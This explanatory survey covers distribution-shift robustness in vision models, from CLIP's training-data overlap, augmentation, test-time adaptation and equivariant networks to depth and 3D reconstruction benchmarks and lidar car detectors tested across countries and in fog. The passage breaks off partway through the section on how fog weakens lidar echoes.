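Exact copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its accuracy. Radford and colleagues looked for overlap between the training images and 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and they estimated that overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset.

But images can be very similar without being copies. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million web images from LAION-400M and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every web image that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining collection was therefore no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training set was.

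For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, and the accuracy of a newly trained CLIP fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP was still about 30 points above the roughly 14% that the linear trend for ImageNet models predicted for a model with the same ordinary accuracy.

That seemed to favour the idea that CLIP had learned general features, but the researchers acknowledged an important gap in their procedure. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of many other animals and objects, so the model could still learn what sketches look like.

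### Removing a whole domain

To address this, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed every drawing, painting and similar image they could detect. They called these images renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand and used some of the web labels to train automatic filters. At least 7.9% of the 200 million web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 study had removed near-duplicates, but at least 6.4% of the images it kept were renditions, so domain contamination remained.

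The researchers set the filters so that 98% of accepted images were classified correctly, and extracted 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on collections of equal size.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
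| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When renditions such as drawings were left out of training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding photographs therefore raised accuracy on renditions but didn't close the gap with a model that had trained on some renditions.

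A modest number of renditions appears to be enough. By the filters' estimates, the random web collection contained roughly 4.5 to 8 million, and replacing photographs until there were 13 million gained only about one more point. (The random collection also contained many images that the filters could not place, some of which may have helped.)

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the ratio of renditions to photographs while keeping the total fixed. The paper's text gives the best ratio as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1. Only a ratio of about 1:1 fits both. When they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. So models do learn something useful about drawings from photographs, though far less efficiently than from drawings.

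These results weaken the claim that scale alone brings generalisation. A larger web collection usually covers more domains, and much of CLIP's success on renditions came from that coverage. But on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary web data. Drawings therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage there, although the web photographs may have included similar poses and backgrounds. The experiment stopped at 57 million images, and recent models train on far more. However, the loss was stable as the data grew fourteenfold, so there is no sign that it would soon disappear.

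Coverage is also poor for specialised images. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, by Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), two versions of CLIP scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

### Data augmentation

Developers who can't collect images from a new domain can alter the ones they have by cropping them, changing their colours or combining such changes at random. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. If colours vary at random in training, a network can't use colour to predict the label. This helps if colour was a shortcut, but not if it was a cue the network needed.

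Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. In the controlled pairs, they created shifts by choosing which combinations of properties appeared in training. For example, an object's colour might predict its shape in 99% of training images but not in the test images. They also used iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, the wildlife, satellite and tissue datasets. The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet-18 with no added method and for four kinds of augmentation.

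| | Controlled shifts | Wildlife, satellite and tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no added method | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| From scratch, augmentation | 69.8% | 51.2% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, no added method | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, augmentation | 83.7% | 68.3% |

When training began from random weights, augmentation gained 7.4 points on controlled shifts but lost 2.7 on the real datasets. With pretraining, it gained 6.7 points on the real datasets, though a difference in network size could produce most of that gain. Jeon and colleagues state that every method used a ResNet-18 for the controlled datasets, but they do not state this for the real ones, where a pretrained ResNet-50 with no added method scored 67.8%.

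Pretraining alone gained 19.1 points on controlled shifts and 7.7 on the real datasets, more than augmentation in both cases.

### DomainBed

Many researchers have designed training algorithms for domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that differences in networks and tuning explained much of the reported progress. They built DomainBed, a common set of tests on seven datasets, to compare eight of these algorithms with ordinary training on the pooled data. In one dataset, PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and a model is trained on three and tested on the fourth. They repeated every choice three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

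Ordinary training averaged 67.0%. The best of the eight, CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across domains, averaged 67.2%. Invariant risk minimisation averaged 66.0%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on several datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that the other algorithms might also have improved on their published results with the same changes.

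Every algorithm also has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that are hard to choose because developers have no labelled images from the new domain. The effect is clearest on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is a misleading cue whose relation to the label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation could find a better solution there, but choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains did not select it. With settings chosen that way, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When the researchers chose settings using labelled images from the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%.

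No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. A later comparison by Jeon and colleagues is a little more favourable. One algorithm for removing misleading cues gained 5.7 points on controlled shifts when trained from scratch, but it lost 3.9 points on the real datasets. Invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training in all four settings.

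### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Developers usually raise a pretrained model's accuracy on a particular task by training it further on labelled examples, which can undo some of its robustness. Radford and colleagues tested a mild form of this training by leaving CLIP's image features unchanged and fitting only a new linear classifier on ImageNet's training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets fell slightly.

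The average combines a clear gain on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet, with losses of 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Robustness fell gradually as the classifier was fitted to more examples. With 16 examples per class, it matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust, and with the full training set, most of the effective robustness was gone. Fang and colleagues cite similar evidence that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

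Weight averaging is a possible remedy. The developer keeps the original weights and, after fine-tuning, blends the two sets:

new weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · fine-tuned weights

For a linear classifier, blending the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose that on a photograph, the original model puts the right class 0.1 behind and the fine-tuned model puts it 0.5 ahead. On a sketch, the original puts the right class 0.4 ahead and the fine-tuned model puts it 0.2 behind. With α = 0.5, the blend puts the right class 0.2 ahead on the photograph and 0.1 ahead on the sketch, so it gets both right. In a deep network, blending weights is not the same as averaging scores, and it tends to work only when both sets of weights come from the same pretrained model.

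*Model soups*, a paper cited in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), averages several fine-tuned models in this way and reports higher accuracy without increasing running time. How much robustness blending restores depends on α, which a developer may have to choose without labels from the new conditions. It also depends on how well the original model performed in those conditions, so blending in the original CLIP would help little with handwritten digits.

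### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model, or its answers, while it is in use, with no new labels. In a typical method, the software makes many altered copies of each incoming image and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then changes a small set of numbers so that the average prediction over these copies has lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

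With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50% and 0.20 when the split is 95% to 5%. Lowering the entropy makes the model's predictions more confident, which helps only if the right class already had the higher probability.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same code and CLIP model. The table gives average accuracy for the best method on each of three kinds of test. The specialised classes include aircraft models, flower species and types of land seen by satellite.

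| Method | What it adjusts | Natural shifts | Specialised classes | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The text embedding of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | An estimate of how common each class is | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Layers that rescale image features | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

The largest gains were about 6 points each on natural shifts and specialised classes and 9.5 on corruptions, each from a different method. DeYO, which gained the most on corruptions, gained less than a point on the other two. Its 35.0% accuracy on corrupted images is still far below the 66.7% that unchanged CLIP scored on clean ones. R-TPT and BCA gained slightly on natural shifts but reduced accuracy on corrupted images to under 5%. Choosing a method therefore requires some knowledge of the kind of shift to expect.

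Longer optimisation added little accuracy for the extra time it took. Taking 20 adjustment steps per image instead of one raised the accuracy of a method called TPT from 52.0% to 56.1%, but took about 15 times as long. Keeping to one step and using more altered copies of each image raised accuracy by nearly as much, 3.8 points. Even with one step, TPT needed about 0.35 seconds per image, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

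Adjustments can also do harm as they accumulate. TPT normally resets the model after each image. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and eventually to about 3%. A confident wrong answer shifts the model towards more wrong answers, and without labels nothing corrects the error.

The gains largely vanished when images of the same class arrived in runs, as they often do in video. Most methods scored close to unchanged CLIP and did worse as the runs became longer. Two methods that were designed for such streams and classify a batch of images together did better with longer runs. The better one, MOON, reached 71.0% in the extreme case where the classes arrived one at a time.

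### Built-in symmetry

Another approach is to build a known regularity into the network, so that it doesn't have to learn it from examples. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, studied quarter-turns, which move the pixels of a square image without blurring them. Their network is equivariant, meaning that rotating the input changes its features in a fixed and predictable way:

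features(rotated image) = P · features(image)

where P only rearranges the features. They based it on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and compared the two on nine datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images.

Trained from scratch, the equivariant network was 10.3 points more accurate on average, with about a sixth of the parameters. The gain ranged from 27.9 points on aircraft models to 1.8 on tissue images, and shrank as the number of training images N grew:

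gain in points ≈ 52.74 − 9.72 · log₁₀ N

The formula gives the equivariant network an advantage of about 14 points over the ordinary one at 10,000 images, 4 at 100,000 and none at about 267,000. After pretraining on ImageNet, the equivariant network was 2.8 points worse. Built-in symmetry appears to substitute for data and to be most useful when neither labelled images nor a pretrained model is available.

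Augmenting the ordinary network's training images with quarter-turns, to teach it the same symmetry, lowered its average accuracy by 7.7 points, perhaps because the upright orientation of most photographs is a useful cue. The equivariant network can use that cue because its features keep track of orientation, so its predictions can change when an image is rotated. Only 69% of them stayed the same after a quarter-turn, compared with 66% for the ordinary network.

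Hölzl and colleagues also tested the networks on new collections. When trained from scratch on one set of pet photographs, the equivariant network led by 15.3 points on dogs from another set, compared with 15.2 on the original. Its lead was 2.3 points on tissue from other hospitals, compared with 1.8 on the original dataset, and 1.5 points on scenes from another dataset, compared with 2.7. Its advantage was thus about the same on new collections as on the original ones, with little sign of extra robustness. After pretraining, it was 4.5 points behind on ImageNet-V2.

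This structure may be more useful than image classification results show, because an aircraft has the same label whichever way it points. Hölzl and colleagues expect more benefit in tasks that require predicting orientation, such as estimating an object's 3D position and direction, but they did not test this.

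## Measuring depth and shape from images

An image classifier can recognise a car without working out how far away it is, but a vehicle or robot needs the distance too. Researchers check distance estimates against laser scans or computer-generated scenes, which supply the true depth of many pixels.

### Why one image does not fix distance

In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height h:

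h = f · H / Z, so Z = f · H / h

The focal length f sets how strongly the lens magnifies. If f is in pixels, the image height h is too. Suppose a car 1.5 m tall is 70 pixels high in an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,400 pixels. Its distance is 1,400 × 1.5 / 70 = 30 m. A toy car 7.5 cm tall and 1.5 m away would also be 70 pixels high.

To estimate a car's distance, a network needs the focal length f as well as the usual size of cars. If it learned the relation between size and distance from a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it puts a 1.5 m tall car that spans 70 pixels at 1,000 × 1.5 / 70 = 21.4 m, even when another lens took the image. Changing the lens is therefore a concept shift, because the same pixels have a different correct distance.

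*What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that models handle differences in focal length between cameras. Metric3D converts all its training data to one standard focal length. UniDepth estimates the direction of the light ray through each pixel and uses it to predict depth. MoGe-2 predicts the shape of the scene first and works out the focal length from that. Other models avoid the problem by predicting only relative depth, which leaves the overall scale unknown.

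Two common measures of accuracy are

relative error = average of |predicted depth − true depth| / true depth

δ₁.₂₅ = share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth

With the wrong lens, every distance in the car's image is too short by a factor of 1.4. The relative error is 29% and δ₁.₂₅ is 0%, although the shape of the scene is correct. Multiplying all the distances by 1.4 makes both scores perfect. Many tests apply such a correction before scoring, so they measure shape and ignore errors of scale.

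### Triangulation

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without knowing the size of anything. Let B be the distance between them. A point that is X metres to the right of the left camera's axis appears at f · X / Z in the left image and at f · (X − B) / Z in the right one. The difference between these positions is the disparity, d:

d = f · B / Z, so Z = f · B / d

Distant points have small disparities, so a small matching error matters more:

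depth error ≈ (Z² / (f · B)) · disparity error

For two cameras 0.5 m apart, each with a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a matching error of half a pixel causes a depth error of about 7 cm at 10 m, 64 cm at 30 m and 7 m at 100 m. Moving the cameras further apart reduces the error, but the two views then overlap less and are harder to match. Blank walls and repeated patterns also cause matching errors.

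Structure from motion extends triangulation to many photographs taken from unknown positions. Software such as COLMAP matches points between images, then adjusts the camera positions and the 3D points until they fit the images. The overall scale is still unknown, because doubling every distance, including those between the cameras, would produce the same photographs.

The method also assumes that the scene stays still. Suppose a camera moves 0.5 m sideways between two frames while a cyclist moves 0.25 m the same way. The disparity is half what it would be for a stationary cyclist, so the calculated distance is twice the true one. If the cyclist keeps pace with the camera, the disparity is zero and the calculated distance is infinite.

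### Models that output geometry in one pass

Neural networks can now produce geometry from images without a separate stage of matching and adjustment. The Depth Anything series began by estimating relative depth from single images. Its first version used about 62 million images without depth labels, according to *ZipDepth* (2026). For the second version, a teacher model learned from computer-generated scenes with exact depths and then labelled real photographs.

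DUSt3R takes two photographs and outputs point maps, which give the 3D position of each pixel in a shared coordinate system. VGGT takes many images at once and outputs camera parameters, depth maps and point maps. According to *VG3R* (2026), π³ removes VGGT's dependence on a reference image, and MapAnything accepts known lens data and predicts distances in metres. Depth Anything 3 also handles several images and predicts the depth of each pixel and the ray through it.

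In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplified VGGT and trained it on far more data. For each image, their model outputs a depth map and nine numbers that describe the camera: four for its rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view. The training data included about 3 million sequences from existing collections and 0.8 million newly labelled videos. Those videos were the 2% of a 40-million-video collection that passed strict checks on whether software could reconstruct them accurately. The checks favoured videos that are easy to reconstruct, though the training data also included synthetic scenes with more extreme motion. In a separate experiment, increasing the training set from about 2,000 to 2 million sequences cut the average error in 3D position from 0.275 to 0.073.

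The table compares results on ETH3D, a set of static scenes, and Sintel, an animated film with a lot of movement. Each model received ten frames per scene. The camera score, out of 100, is based on the share of image pairs whose relative camera position and rotation are accurate to within 3°, with extra credit for smaller errors. MegaSaM is a slower method that combines a depth network with an adjustment stage designed for moving scenes.

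| Model | ETH3D, δ₁.₂₅ | ETH3D, cameras | Sintel, δ₁.₂₅ | Sintel, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaSaM | 94.8% | 5.9 | 74.1% | 22.5 |
| VGGT | 97.4% | 18.8 | 79.2% | 15.0 |
| π³ | 99.6% | 35.3 | 82.5% | 14.8 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 99.6% | 46.1 | 86.1% | 16.2 |
| VGGT-Ω, 1 billion parameters | 99.8% | 51.5 | 89.9% | 35.5 |
| VGGT-Ω, 10 billion parameters | 99.8% | 56.3 | 93.5% | 40.0 |

On static scenes, the newer models put almost every pixel within 25% of its true depth, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. Movement in the scene still causes errors, especially in estimating the camera's position. VGGT-Ω's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the model also came first among 52 in an independent comparison, *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

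### From public tests to new scenes

Chen and colleagues tested the models on 23 public datasets and on 30 scenes they recorded with a handheld laser scanner and three cameras. The new scenes include museum halls, stations, markets and streets. For depth from a single image, the lowest relative error was 4.0% on the public datasets and 14.2% on the new scenes. The median model's error rose from 6.8% to 23.0%. Chen and colleagues calculated these errors after fitting the best scale and offset to each prediction, so the increase reflects errors in shape.

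Tilted cameras seem to be a major cause. The front camera was nearly upright, while the two side cameras were rotated by a median of 50° about the viewing direction. In the same places, three leading models had a little over twice the error on the tilted views. The error of MoGe-3, the best specialised single-image model, rose from 9.8% at tilts below 15° to 23.5% at 60° or more. Most training images have the ground at the bottom and the sky at the top, and the models apparently rely on this as a shortcut. But the side cameras also saw more sky and more building fronts, and Chen and colleagues did not test tilt alone by rotating the same image.

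Distance also caused errors. In a closer analysis, all ten models underestimated the distance to surfaces more than 20 m away. With their average errors, they would estimate that a wall 30 m away was between about 11 m and 25 m away. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor can't fix this, because the same models were much more accurate between 1 and 5 m.

The scoring method also affects the reported error. Fitting the scale by ordinary least squares, which gives a few large errors a lot of influence, raised VGGT-Ω's relative error from 6.6% to 10.4% on the same predictions. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

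### Errors of scale

Jiang and colleagues tested how well models estimate distances in metres, without correcting the scale of the estimates first. They ran 11 kinds of model on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, some with and some without the true lens data. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels had an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%.

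Average accuracy can hide these failures. When given lens data, MoGe-3 had almost the same average δ₁.₂₅ on the driving dataset KITTI (92.6%) as on ETH3D (92.7%), but it failed on 0.3% of KITTI images and 5.5% of ETH3D images.

In 78.8% of all failures, the predicted shape of the scene was accurate and only the scale was wrong. Multiplying each prediction by the ideal scale factor corrected 98.3% of the failures. That factor came from the true depths, so 98.3% is an upper limit, but it suggests that one known length in a scene could correct most of them.

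Lens data reduced MoGe-3's failure rate from 23.8% to 7.7% and MoGe-2's from 20.5% to 8.1%. *FoundationGeo* (2026), which describes another of the models, attributes much of the remaining error on four datasets to unfamiliar focal lengths, but they can't explain all of it. Jiang and colleagues selected indoor images on which other models had failed, then gave two models the true focal length. Each still failed on 91% of those images, compared with 9% and 27% of the dataset's other images.

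Many of the difficult images showed an empty table, with nothing of familiar size in view. The dataset includes the same views, filmed by a robot arm, with and without objects on the table. The average failure rate was 49% without objects and 30% with them, so the models use objects to judge scale.

More detail doesn't always help. In four recordings of boards with posters or printed wrapping, the models typically underestimated distances by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. A poster can be any size, so a picture on it is an unreliable guide to scale. Recordings without the printed patterns showed no such consistent error, but their camera paths also differed, so the patterns may not be the only cause.

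### Glass, mirrors and flat pictures

*SeeGroup* (2026) points out that one pixel in an image of a window can have several correct depths, one for the glass and one for each surface behind it. Which depth a model predicts depends partly on its training labels. *Marigold V2* (2026) describes a model that tended to predict the depth of the glass because its training data labelled glass that way. Further training on the surfaces behind the glass reduced the model's relative error for those surfaces from 13.7% to 8.2%. A robot that could walk into a glass door needs a model that predicts the depth of the glass instead.

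In *Less Than Meets the Eye*, Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) tested how well twelve depth networks locate the nearest surface that would stop a physical probe. In 36.9% of images containing mirrors, the networks placed this surface behind the glass. In scenes containing posters, printed sheets and monitors, their errors were larger inside the picture than outside it 33.4% of the time.

Moving the camera can reveal that a picture is flat, because everything in it shifts as a single sheet, while the parts of a real corridor shift by different amounts depending on their depth. Karim and colleagues calculated both patterns and chose the one that better matched a second photograph. This reduced the twelve networks' median error on the surfaces by 31.5%. Movement helps less with mirrors, since a reflected corridor shifts exactly as a real corridor behind the glass would. To detect a mirror,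 a system needs another cue, such as the camera's reflection.

A network given several views doesn't necessarily use the extra information. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that flat pictures and screens also mislead the multi-view networks DUSt3R and VGGT. Depth sensors can fail too. According to *When Depth Lies* (2026), they can return no measurement for a transparent object, or the distance to whatever is behind it.

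Scores for whole images can make these failures look small. On photographs of transparent objects, *OptiGeo* (2026) reports relative errors of only 2.9% for a Depth Anything 3 model and 2.0% for VGGT. But the errors are concentrated around the objects, which may be what a robot has to grasp.

### Few views, movement and bad weather

One-pass models can fail when the views are too far apart. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) tested models with cameras spread around an object and found that VGGT and a version of π³ produced inconsistent shapes, including surfaces that no image supported. VGGT-Ω was more robust.

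Fast camera movement causes a similar problem in video. Chen and colleagues measured drift, the accumulated error in the camera's path. Fourteen one-pass models drifted by at most 18.2% on a standard indoor dataset, where the camera moved about 10 cm between frames. On the new scenes, where it moved about 55 cm, they drifted by 42% to 221%. A system called Pi-Long, which divides a recording into overlapping chunks and joins the results, drifted by only about 14%. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 46 cm between frames at 30 frames per second, so results on slow indoor recordings are a poor guide to performance in driving.

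Moving objects make depth and shape harder to measure. *DynamicVGGT* (2026) states that earlier one-pass models struggle with large driving scenes full of movement, but it introduces a competing method, so this is not an independent assessment.

Evidence on bad weather is less complete. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) reports that models trained on its driving images became less accurate at night and even less accurate in rain, sometimes producing an almost uniform depth map. Models trained on other data had nearly the same scores in all conditions, but a model can also be equally inaccurate in sun and rain.

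*OpenDepth* (2026) reports leading results on several night and bad-weather datasets, but outperforming other models doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses in those conditions. *MetricAnything* (2026) presents example depth maps for images taken in rain, in fog and through fisheye lenses, but examples are weaker evidence than measured errors.

*RealX3D* (2025) tested one-pass models on real scenes with smoke, low light, blur, reflections and moving obstructions. The models' estimates of camera position stayed fairly accurate, even in conditions where structure from motion often fails, but the shapes they reconstructed deteriorated much more. A robot using these models could therefore estimate its own position well but get the shapes of nearby obstacles wrong.

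Changes in lighting between views can also cause failures. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) found that VGGT handled these changes better than a standard matching method did, but failed more often when they were extreme. It did well when both views had the same unusual lighting, so the mismatch was probably the main difficulty.

### 3D information in general vision models

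Some models contain 3D information even though nobody trained them to measure depth. To look for it, researchers freeze a model's weights and train a small network, called a probe, to predict depth or camera position from the model's internal features. *SeeSE3* (2026) cautions that a powerful probe can show that the information exists without showing that the model organises it usefully.

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) compared four models with the same kind of probe. Better results have lower values for the two errors and a higher camera score.

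| Model | Original training | 3D point error | Depth error | Camera score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Still images | 2.81 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| V-JEPA | Predicting hidden parts of video | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| WAN2.1 | Generating video | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The video generator did best on all three measures, ahead of a model trained specifically for reconstruction. This may be because objects in a convincing video must keep their shape as the camera moves. With a smaller probe, the models ranked in the same order on 3D point error, so the ranking doesn't depend on a particularly powerful probe. Developers have begun to use this information in VG3R, a reconstruction model built on WAN2.1.

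A probe might also succeed by using 2D image cues that correlate with depth. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tested this by using probes at camera positions outside their training range. Simple linear probes for viewing direction still worked for seven of eight models, but probes for the visible layout failed. The viewing-direction result is better evidence of a real 3D representation, though it concerns only one property of a scene.

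Models that answer in text may lose some of the information in their features. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models performed 21.7% worse on depth and 45.5% worse on matching points between images when they had to answer in words.

### Depth from multimodal models

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with specialised networks on standard vision tasks. Most of the multimodal models could output only text, so the researchers divided each image into small regions and asked the models which of two regions was further away. They combined many of these answers into a depth ranking of the whole image. To find the surface normals (the directions that surfaces face), they asked which of two regions faced more to the right, upwards or forwards.

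On 100 computer-generated indoor images, GPT-4o answered 70.6% of the depth comparisons correctly, o4-mini 74.1%, and Omnidata, a specialised network, 93.7%. GPT-4o still answered 54.2% correctly when given a blank image, because it tended to treat regions higher in the picture as further away.

The models did worse on surface direction. For left and right, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of −0.14 with the true ranking, slightly worse than random. Omnidata scored 0.64 under the same restrictions, close to the maximum the method allowed. o4-mini scored 0.22, and the reasoning models generally did better on geometry than GPT-4o.

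In November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked three newer models to estimate depth at a grid of 16 × 16 points per image. Averaged over the public datasets and the new scenes, the relative error was 23.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, 26.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.0% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 10.8% for VGGT-Ω. Gemini's error was slightly below DUSt3R's 24.7% on single images, although DUSt3R had more pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

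The coarse grid limits the detail that a multimodal model can show, and the way the model is prompted can greatly affect its score. Ramachandran and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score for locating objects from 17.7 to 60.6 by replacing one direct question with a series of smaller ones. The newer models might also do better if prompted differently. But some of their errors were too large to be explained by the grid. For a library corridor, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra returned almost flat depth maps with errors of about 40%, although a grid of 256 points is enough to show that a corridor recedes.

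## Driving perception across cities, weather and sensors

A depth map gives the distance to the surface seen at each pixel, but a car has to plan its path around whole objects. A 3D detector describes each object with a box, which has a class, a confidence score and seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading.

### From points or pixels to boxes

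*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) sorts detectors by the sensors they use. A lidar scan is an unordered list of points, so many lidar detectors divide the space around the car into small cells called voxels. They summarise the points in each occupied voxel as a list of features, then run a 3D version of an image network over the grid. Others, such as PointRCNN, work on the points directly, proposing rough boxes and refining them in a second stage.

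A camera-only detector also has to estimate depth. The simplest ones process each image separately and then merge the results. BEVFormer instead combines current and earlier images from all the cameras into one overhead map of the scene. Fused detectors use both cameras and lidar. Some attach image features to the lidar points, while BEVFusion converts both inputs to a shared overhead map before detecting objects.

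The usual score is average precision (AP). Researchers rank a detector's boxes by confidence, go down the list, and work out precision and recall after each box. On KITTI, a set of recordings from around Karlsruhe in Germany,

AP = (1/40) · Σ p(r), for r = 1/40, 2/40, …, 1

where p(r) is the highest precision the detector reaches at a recall of at least r, or zero if it never reaches that recall. Suppose there are four cars and the detector draws four boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 100% up to a recall of 50% and 75% up to a recall of 75%, and the detector never finds the fourth car. Its AP is (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.75) / 40, or about 69%.

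KITTI counts a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union above 0.7. This is strict in three dimensions, where a perfectly centred box 10% too small in every direction scores 0.9³ = 0.73 and passes, but one 12% too small scores 0.68 and fails. nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, so its mean average precision (mAP), averaged over ten classes, ignores errors in box size.

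### Training in Germany and testing in the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained lidar detectors on each of five driving datasets and tested them on the others. The table shows how well a PointRCNN detector trained on KITTI found unobstructed cars within 30 m in Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The overhead score ignores height.

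| Detector tested on Waymo data | AP, overhead | AP, 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to every box | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same, after more training on KITTI cars resized to match Waymo's average | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Same, after more training on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Same, with each detected car given its true size | not reported | 77.1 |
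| Trained on Waymo | 90.1 | 85.3 |

The German-trained detector mostly found the American cars but drew the wrong boxes. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to below 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as detectors trained on it. Car size was the main problem. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 m long, and in Germany it was a hatchback about 4 m long. Lidar reaches only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the position of the far end based on the cars in its training data. This is partly a concept shift, because the same points on a rear bumper now correspond to a longer box.

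Resizing the cars in the training data recovered 41 of the 73 points lost, and it required only the average dimensions of American cars, not labelled American scenes. Enlarging the output boxes fixed the overhead score but not the 3D score, so the remaining error was mostly vertical. Using the cars' true sizes recovered about 65 points, an upper limit for this kind of correction.

Car size explains less of the drop between some other pairs of datasets. A detector trained in Miami and Pittsburgh scored 33.9 on KITTI, and using the true car sizes raised this only to 59.2, while a detector trained on KITTI scored 82.5. Lidar also differs between datasets. Waymo's recordings have about ten times as many lidar points per car as nuScenes's, and a detector trained on nuScenes had a higher overhead score on Waymo data (78.8) than on nuScenes itself (73.4). Wang and colleagues suggest that good sensors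 matter more when a detector is used than when it is trained.

Later work treats a change of sensor as a separate kind of domain shift. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) contrasts nuScenes, which was recorded with a single roof lidar, with buses that carry a lidar at each corner. *AutoExpert* (2025) found it hard to transfer a lidar detector between two datasets whose sensors differed in range, field of view and point density. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) extends the problem to drones and legged robots, whose viewing height and motion differ from a car's.

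Pooling datasets doesn't reliably help detectors. *UniFlow* (2025) suggests that this is because each dataset defines its classes differently. Estimating how each lidar point moves needs no classes, and for this task, training on several datasets improved results both on those datasets and on ones not used in training.

### What weather does to each sensor

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. For an object at distance R,

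echo in fog = echo in clear air · e^(−2αR)

where α measures the density of the fog. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, use this formula to simulate fog. With α = 0.02 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m, an object 50 m away returns 14% of its normal echo, and one 100 m away returns 2%. The droplets also reflect some light straight back. If that reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar records a false point in the air.

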